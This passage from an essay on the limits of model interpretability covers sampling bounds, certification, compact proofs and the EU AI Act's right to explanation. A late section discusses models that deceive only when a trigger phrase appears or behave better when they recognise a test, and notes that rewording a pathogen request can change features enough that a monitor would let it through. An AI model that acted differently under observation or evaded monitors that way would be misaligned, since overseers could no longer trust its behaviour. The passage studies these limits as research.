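4. The surrogates share a description short enough for a person to grasp.
5. Therefore, that person understands the model's general behaviour.

The inference from local to global understanding works for f = x₁·x₂. A hundred tangent planes cover the square with an error of at most 0.01, and one sentence describes them all: the slope for each input equals the value of the other input at the point of tangency. The inference fails for the ReLU network trained on credit data. Each linear surrogate was exact, but almost every applicant had a different one, and no short description of them all was available.

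Many claims about a model need only some of these premises:

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| "The model sometimes uses this mechanism" | one faithful explanation, confirmed by experiment |
| "It does so in most cases" | faithful explanations of a random sample |
| "It never does this" | coverage of every input, with a limit on the error |
| "It will do so on new kinds of input" | a reason for the mechanism to carry over |

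None of these claims requires a short description, since a computer could check a million surrogates, more than a person could read. But a short description can make the check feasible, because a proof can then cover many inputs at once.

All four claims are about the model, and a claim about the world needs further evidence. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. In 42% of them, the researchers drew conclusions about the data instead of the model, such as which smartphone features customers prefer.

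Such conclusions can be wrong even when the model is accurate. Suppose sales rise by 2 for each unit of advertising, the model has learned this exactly, and average advertising is 5 units. For a shop with 3 units, the SHAP value of advertising is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4. Someone who reads this as the effect of advertising will conclude that advertising hurts sales. Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean, which here gives the correct effect of 2. They still recommend using explanations only to suggest hypotheses about the data, not to confirm them.

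### One case

A single validated case can show that a model sometimes uses a mechanism. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98. This is good evidence that those features helped produce the last digit of this sum, even if the model computes other sums differently.

One case can also refute a universal claim. If deleting the word "Posting" from one message changes a classifier's output from "Atheism" to "Christianity", the classifier doesn't judge messages by their religious content alone. The evidence comes from running the classifier on the changed message, so the conclusion holds even if the surrogate that highlighted the word was poor.

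But the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that researchers can identify a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. It is therefore safer to conclude that the model uses the identified pathway in this case than that the pathway fully explains the behaviour.

### Most cases

To claim that a mechanism operates in most cases, researchers need a random sample of the inputs that the model receives in use. Suppose they draw 300 prompts at random and confirm the mechanism in 270 of them. They can then estimate, with 95% confidence, that it operates in 90% of all such prompts, give or take about 3.4 percentage points. The calculation is the same however many prompts there are and however complicated the model is. Researchers could not draw the same conclusion from 270 case studies chosen because they looked promising, since those are not a random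 sample.

A model may still fail on some inputs even if a sample contains no failures. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 random inputs is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Three thousand successes therefore give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. The model could still fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million random inputs without a failure.

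Each of these inputs needs its own check, which takes little compute if the claim concerns only the model's output. Confirming a mechanism takes much more. One exact method needed five hours per prompt on GPT-2 Large, and at that rate 3,000 prompts would take 625 days of computing.

### Every case

A claim that something never happens is different, because a single exception among the untested inputs makes it false. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) examines how many labelled examples it takes to prove that a model computes exactly the intended function.

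The argument starts from a correct model whose inputs are strings of bits. A fixed set of t bits can take 2ᵗ patterns, one of which is all ones. Each pattern defines an altered model that gives wrong answers on at least half of the inputs with that pattern and behaves like the original on all others. No two altered models make a mistake on the same input, so each example can expose at most one of them. Ruling them all out therefore takes at least 2ᵗ examples, which is about a trillion for t = 40.

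Such alterations require very little extra capacity. One more attention head and six more numbers in the residual stream are enough in the type of transformer studied. The problem becomes far easier if some errors are tolerable, because the number of examples needed to prove that the error rate is below a fixed percentage grows only moderately with the length of the input.

Training may not produce models like these, so Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also looked for errors in ordinary trained networks. They trained 150 transformers to decide whether a proposed sum of two ten-bit numbers was correct. All 150 made no errors on two checks of up to 20,000 pairs of numbers each. On about 3.1 million further examples, ten made mistakes, typically about five each, and no two made the same mistake. Catching all ten with 95% probability by random sampling would have required 3,010,601 examples, or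 96% of the test set.

With five errors in three million, these models were accurate enough for most purposes, but not for someone who has to rule out every error. Examples alone hardly helped with that, because ruling out errors on untested inputs requires some way to reason about many inputs at once.

Software for verifying neural networks does this by computing with whole sets of inputs. For example, if x₁ lies between 0.7 and 0.9 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, then x₁·x₂ must lie between 0.28 and 0.54, a single calculation that covers infinitely many inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses such software to find circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full model throughout a region of inputs.

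*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) applies a similar method to attention heads. Earlier research had given two heads in GPT-2 the same label because both tend to attend from a repeated name to its earlier occurrence. Zhang and colleagues took 60 prompts and let every number in the embeddings vary by up to 0.0005. They could prove that the most-attended token stayed the same on all 60 prompts for one head, but on only one prompt for the other.

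The second head failed to attend to the expected token on 24 of the 60 unchanged prompts, so a larger sample would have revealed part of the difference without any proof. The certified regions are also tiny. By the paper's calibration, changes two to four times as large are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the guarantee covers a continuous region that contains no other prompt.

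Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, choose a region that does contain other prompts. For each word, they include the embeddings of its synonyms and every point between them. They calculate an upper bound on how far a transcoder's output can be from the output of the MLP it replaces anywhere in that region. In GPT-2, this bound was substantial in every layer and grew in later ones. The largest errors they actually found grew too, so the increase doesn't just come from a loose bound. The method handles each layer separately, because verifying a whole language model still takes too much computation.

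### New kinds of input

A random sample of today's inputs, however large, doesn't support a claim about inputs of a different kind. A network that has learned x₁·x₂ perfectly on the square could output anything at (3, 3). Extending the claim to such inputs requires a reason to expect the mechanism to still operate there, and the circuit transfer tests show that similar wording isn't a sufficient reason.

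For simple machines, a theorem can justify generalizing from tested inputs to all inputs. Two machines that read a string one symbol at a time and have five internal states each can be in at most 25 combinations of states. If they ever give different answers, the shortest string that reveals the difference never repeats a combination, because cutting out the loop would give a shorter string that also reveals it. That string therefore has at most 24 symbols, so if the machines agree on every string of up to 24 symbols, they agree on all longer ones.

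*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves a result of this kind for transformers that calculate with fixed precision. If two such transformers agree on every input up to a certain length, they agree on inputs of any length. In this simplest version of the theorem, the number of inputs on which they must agree grows exponentially with that length. The theorem also covers only inputs that are new in their length, such as a longer sum. Nobody has an equivalent theorem for a new topic or a new kind of user.

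### Whether an imperfect explanation is good enough

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (Rudin, 2019) rejects explaining complex models after the fact. An explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation, even one that agrees with the model on 90% of inputs, is wrong for some inputs, and a reader usually can't tell which ones. Günther and colleagues quote Rudin as calling such explanations "misleading and often wrong". For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends a model that people can read directly, such as a short scoring table.

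This is good advice where a readable model performs as well as a complex one. The credit data may be such a case, since one or two linear models predicted new cases as well as the neural network did. The advice is of little use for language, because nobody has a readable model that writes like a large language model. A short formula is also not always readable, and people struggled with the eight-feature formula for apartment prices.

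Rudin's dilemma also doesn't rule out every use of an imperfect surrogate, because an explanation that is wrong about some inputs can still be right about the ones a claim concerns. The dilemma is decisive against using such a surrogate to show that a model never does something, but not against using it to show what the model did in one case.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, goes further and argues that inaccuracy need not prevent understanding. Scientists regularly use models they know are false, such as one of a gas whose molecules take up no space. These idealisations leave out detail so that people can see what matters, and Fleisher argues that a surrogate can do the same.

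Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter had already compared surrogates to scientific models in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2019), but drew a less favourable conclusion. A scientific approximation is useful to people who know where it applies. Explanations of machine learning models often come without that information, so readers can easily apply them where they don't hold.

The textbook formula for a pendulum illustrates both points. The force on a pendulum depends on the sine of its angle θ, but physicists replace sin θ with θ, its tangent line at zero. The resulting formula is a very successful local surrogate. The approximation is off by 0.5% at 10 degrees and by 57% at 90 degrees. Physicists can use it safely because they know the error is never more than θ³/6.

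Fleisher is right that a false model can teach us something true. But the comparison with science justifies only surrogates that come with a specified region where they apply and a limit on their error there. Anchors and guarantee regions provide something like this, while a list of LIME weights alone does not.

### From a mechanism to a proof

For a pendulum, a short calculation gives the error. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) try to do the same for a trained transformer, using an account of how it works to prove a guarantee that covers all its inputs.

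To prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy, researchers write a program that reads the model's weights and calculates a number b, and they prove that the model's true accuracy is never below b. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the program performs. Running the model on every possible input gives the exact accuracy, but this proof is as long as it could reasonably be and requires no understanding. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a high accuracy with a short proof, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a test of both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

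The transformer in this experiment has one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP. It reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starts, which averaged 99.92% accuracy. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the number one below it, and it copies whatever it attends to. For the input 3, 17, 20, 9, it attends about 41 times as much to 20 as to 17, so the model outputs 20.

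A proof that checks every input must cover 64⁴ sequences, or about 16.8 million. A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention forms a weighted average. If the model is right on certain simpler sequences made from an input's numbers, it must be right on that input too. The simpler sequences keep the largest and the last number and contain at most one other value. For 3, 17, 20, 9, they include 3, 3, 20, 9 and 17, 17, 20, 9. Still shorter proofs group many sequences and assume the worst case for each group.

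| Method of proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Assume the worst about groups of sequences | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the direct path from input to output | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same simplification, with a cruder limit on its error | 4 million | 0.0003% |

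The shorter proofs guarantee a lower accuracy because they rely more on the explanation, which isn't perfectly faithful. Among proofs of similar length, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for copies of the model that fitted the explanation better. So the gap between guaranteed and true accuracy partly measures how much the explanation misses.

Random sampling is better for a claim about most inputs. Testing 3,000 random sequences would typically show, with 95% confidence, that the accuracy is at least about 99.7%, which is higher than any of the short proofs guarantees. But the proof that checks only the simpler sequences guarantees that the model is right on every one of about 16 million specific inputs, which a sample of 3,000 could not do.

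Researchers have since applied the method to small networks with nonlinear layers. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. They found that its MLP approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying one thin rectangle under a curve. The actual error was between 3% and 5%, but their short proof could only give upper bounds of 48% to 70%. They could not efficiently calculate how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel, so the proof has to assume that much of this cancellation doesn't happen.

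Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to judge between explanations. Two earlier papers had given different accounts of how small networks learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Wu and colleagues could not derive a useful guarantee of accuracy from either account. From their own explanation, they derived a proof that ran three times faster than testing every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. A false explanation would weaken the guarantee but not invalidate it. For the other 55%, the explanation may be incomplete, or the proof's lower bound on accuracy may be too loose.

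### How the unexplained parts add up

Experiments often test an explanation by replacing everything it leaves out with an average value or zero. A proof has to replace the omitted parts with whatever would harm the model's accuracy most, which is a far stricter test. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which moves the output up or down by 0.01. Their total is typically about 0.1 if the directions are random, but 1 if they all point the same way. A proof that doesn't establish the directions has to allow for a total of 1.

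A little knowledge of how the parts are related can help a lot. Let y and z each be 0 or 1, and suppose we want the smallest possible value of

y + (−y + z/10)

Minimizing each part separately gives 0 + (−1) = −1, which is too low because y would have to be 0 in one part and 1 in the other. The true minimum is 0. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this error by moving the part of the second term that depends on y into the first term before minimizing. This step raises the accuracy guaranteed by the proof that groups sequences from 34.9% to 70.2%.

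They could not always find such a relation. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and a very simple matrix approximates the product closely. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why, in practice, small errors don't build up in a network.

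Depth makes this problem worse. *BlockCert* (2025) gives a formula for a model made of L blocks, each of which has a simplified replacement:

total error ≤ Σ ε_i · L_(i+1) · L_(i+2) · … · L_(L−1), summed over blocks i = 0 to L − 1

Here ε_i is the error of the replacement for block i, and L_j is the largest factor by which block j can magnify a difference in its input. With 20 blocks that each have an error of 0.01, the total error is at most 0.2 if no block magnifies differences, but the limit rises to about 66 if each block can magnify them by a factor of 1.5. *BlockCert* applies the formula to TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, but it estimates the errors from a set of test prompts and explicitly doesn't offer a guarantee for every input.

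One option is to calculate the errors' typical effect instead of their worst possible effect. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, estimates a network's average loss from its weights, without running it on any inputs. For wide, untrained networks, this was substantially more efficient than random sampling. If the method worked on trained networks, it could help estimate the frequency of failures too rare to appear in a sample. But an estimate can't establish that a failure never happens, which requires a proof.

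### Claims that a model doesn't deceive

People concerned with AI safety want to use interpretability to show that a model doesn't deceive its users. How hard this is depends on which claim they mean.

One well-tested case is enough to show that a model sometimes deceives. Researchers would need evidence that the model internally represented a statement as false, asserted it anyway, and changed what it asserted when they changed the representation.

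Showing that deception is rare requires a random sample and a detector with a known error rate. If the detector misses half of all deceptive answers, 3,000 clean results put an upper bound of about 0.2% on the rate of deception, instead of 0.1%. The sample must also resemble real use, because a model that can recognise tests and behaves better during them could pass every test and still deceive people in real use.

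Showing that a model never deceives is much harder, because it could deceive only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. The altered models in the argument about examples behave this way, and random prompts would almost never contain the phrase. A proof could cover such prompts in principle, but Gross and colleagues note that their method can only establish properties that have a formal specification. "Never deceives" is much harder to specify formally than "outputs the largest number".

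Finding no features for deception inside the model doesn't rule out deception either. The features may not capture the relevant computation. In one Claude 3.5 Haiku graph, for example, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term. Rewording a prompt can also change which features are active, even if its meaning stays the same. In an example from Ladner and Althoff, the most active features for a request about growing a pathogen culture concerned pathogens. After a slight rewording, they concerned workplace culture, and a monitor that relied on them would have let the request through.

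Ladner and Althoff searched for rewordings that changed the 20 most active features as much as possible in five families of models. Averaged over layers, between 11 and 18 of the 20 remained after one word was replaced with a synonym, and between 5 and 14 remained after the whole sentence was rephrased. Some of these feature changes may reflect real changes in the models, since GPT-2 predicted a different next word after 21% of the single-word replacements. Special training brought one set of GPT-2 features much closer to the model, but even then only two or three of the top 20 provably stayed active.

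*Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that explaining a mechanism falls clearly short of guaranteeing safety. Researchers may confirm a mechanism by experiment and still be unable to control the behaviour through it, and an intervention that works on one model may fail on another. Interpretability can therefore provide evidence that a model is deceptive far more easily than evidence that it isn't.

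### The right to an explanation in EU law

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person can ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision about them and of the main elements of that decision. This is much less than a guarantee about the whole model. The right applies when the organisation made the decision on the basis of the system's output, and the decision significantly affects the person in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those that assess people's creditworthiness.

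According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III until 2 December 2027. The effect on Article 86 is less clear. The article is not in the chapter on high-risk systems, which suggests that the general date applies, but the right it grants covers only decisions based on high-risk systems. People may therefore be unable to rely on that right with confidence before December 2027.

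Article 86 concerns individual decisions, so a local explanation seems to be the right kind. A bank that says "your debts counted against you" makes a claim about one applicant, and it can support that claim without understanding its whole model. But Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local methods meet the requirement. An applicant should at least in principle be able to check or contest an explanation, and according to the paper's informativeness results, the usual explanations of a complex model give the applicant nothing to check.

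How much the bank has to add to its explanation of a refusal depends on what the applicant wants to know. If the applicant asks whether paying off a loan would have changed the decision, the bank can find out by running the model on one other input. If the applicant asks how much debt would have been acceptable, the explanation has to hold over a range of inputs, and the bank should state that range. If the applicant suspects that the bank treats people from one neighbourhood worse, the question is about many decisions, and no explanation of a single refusal can answer it.
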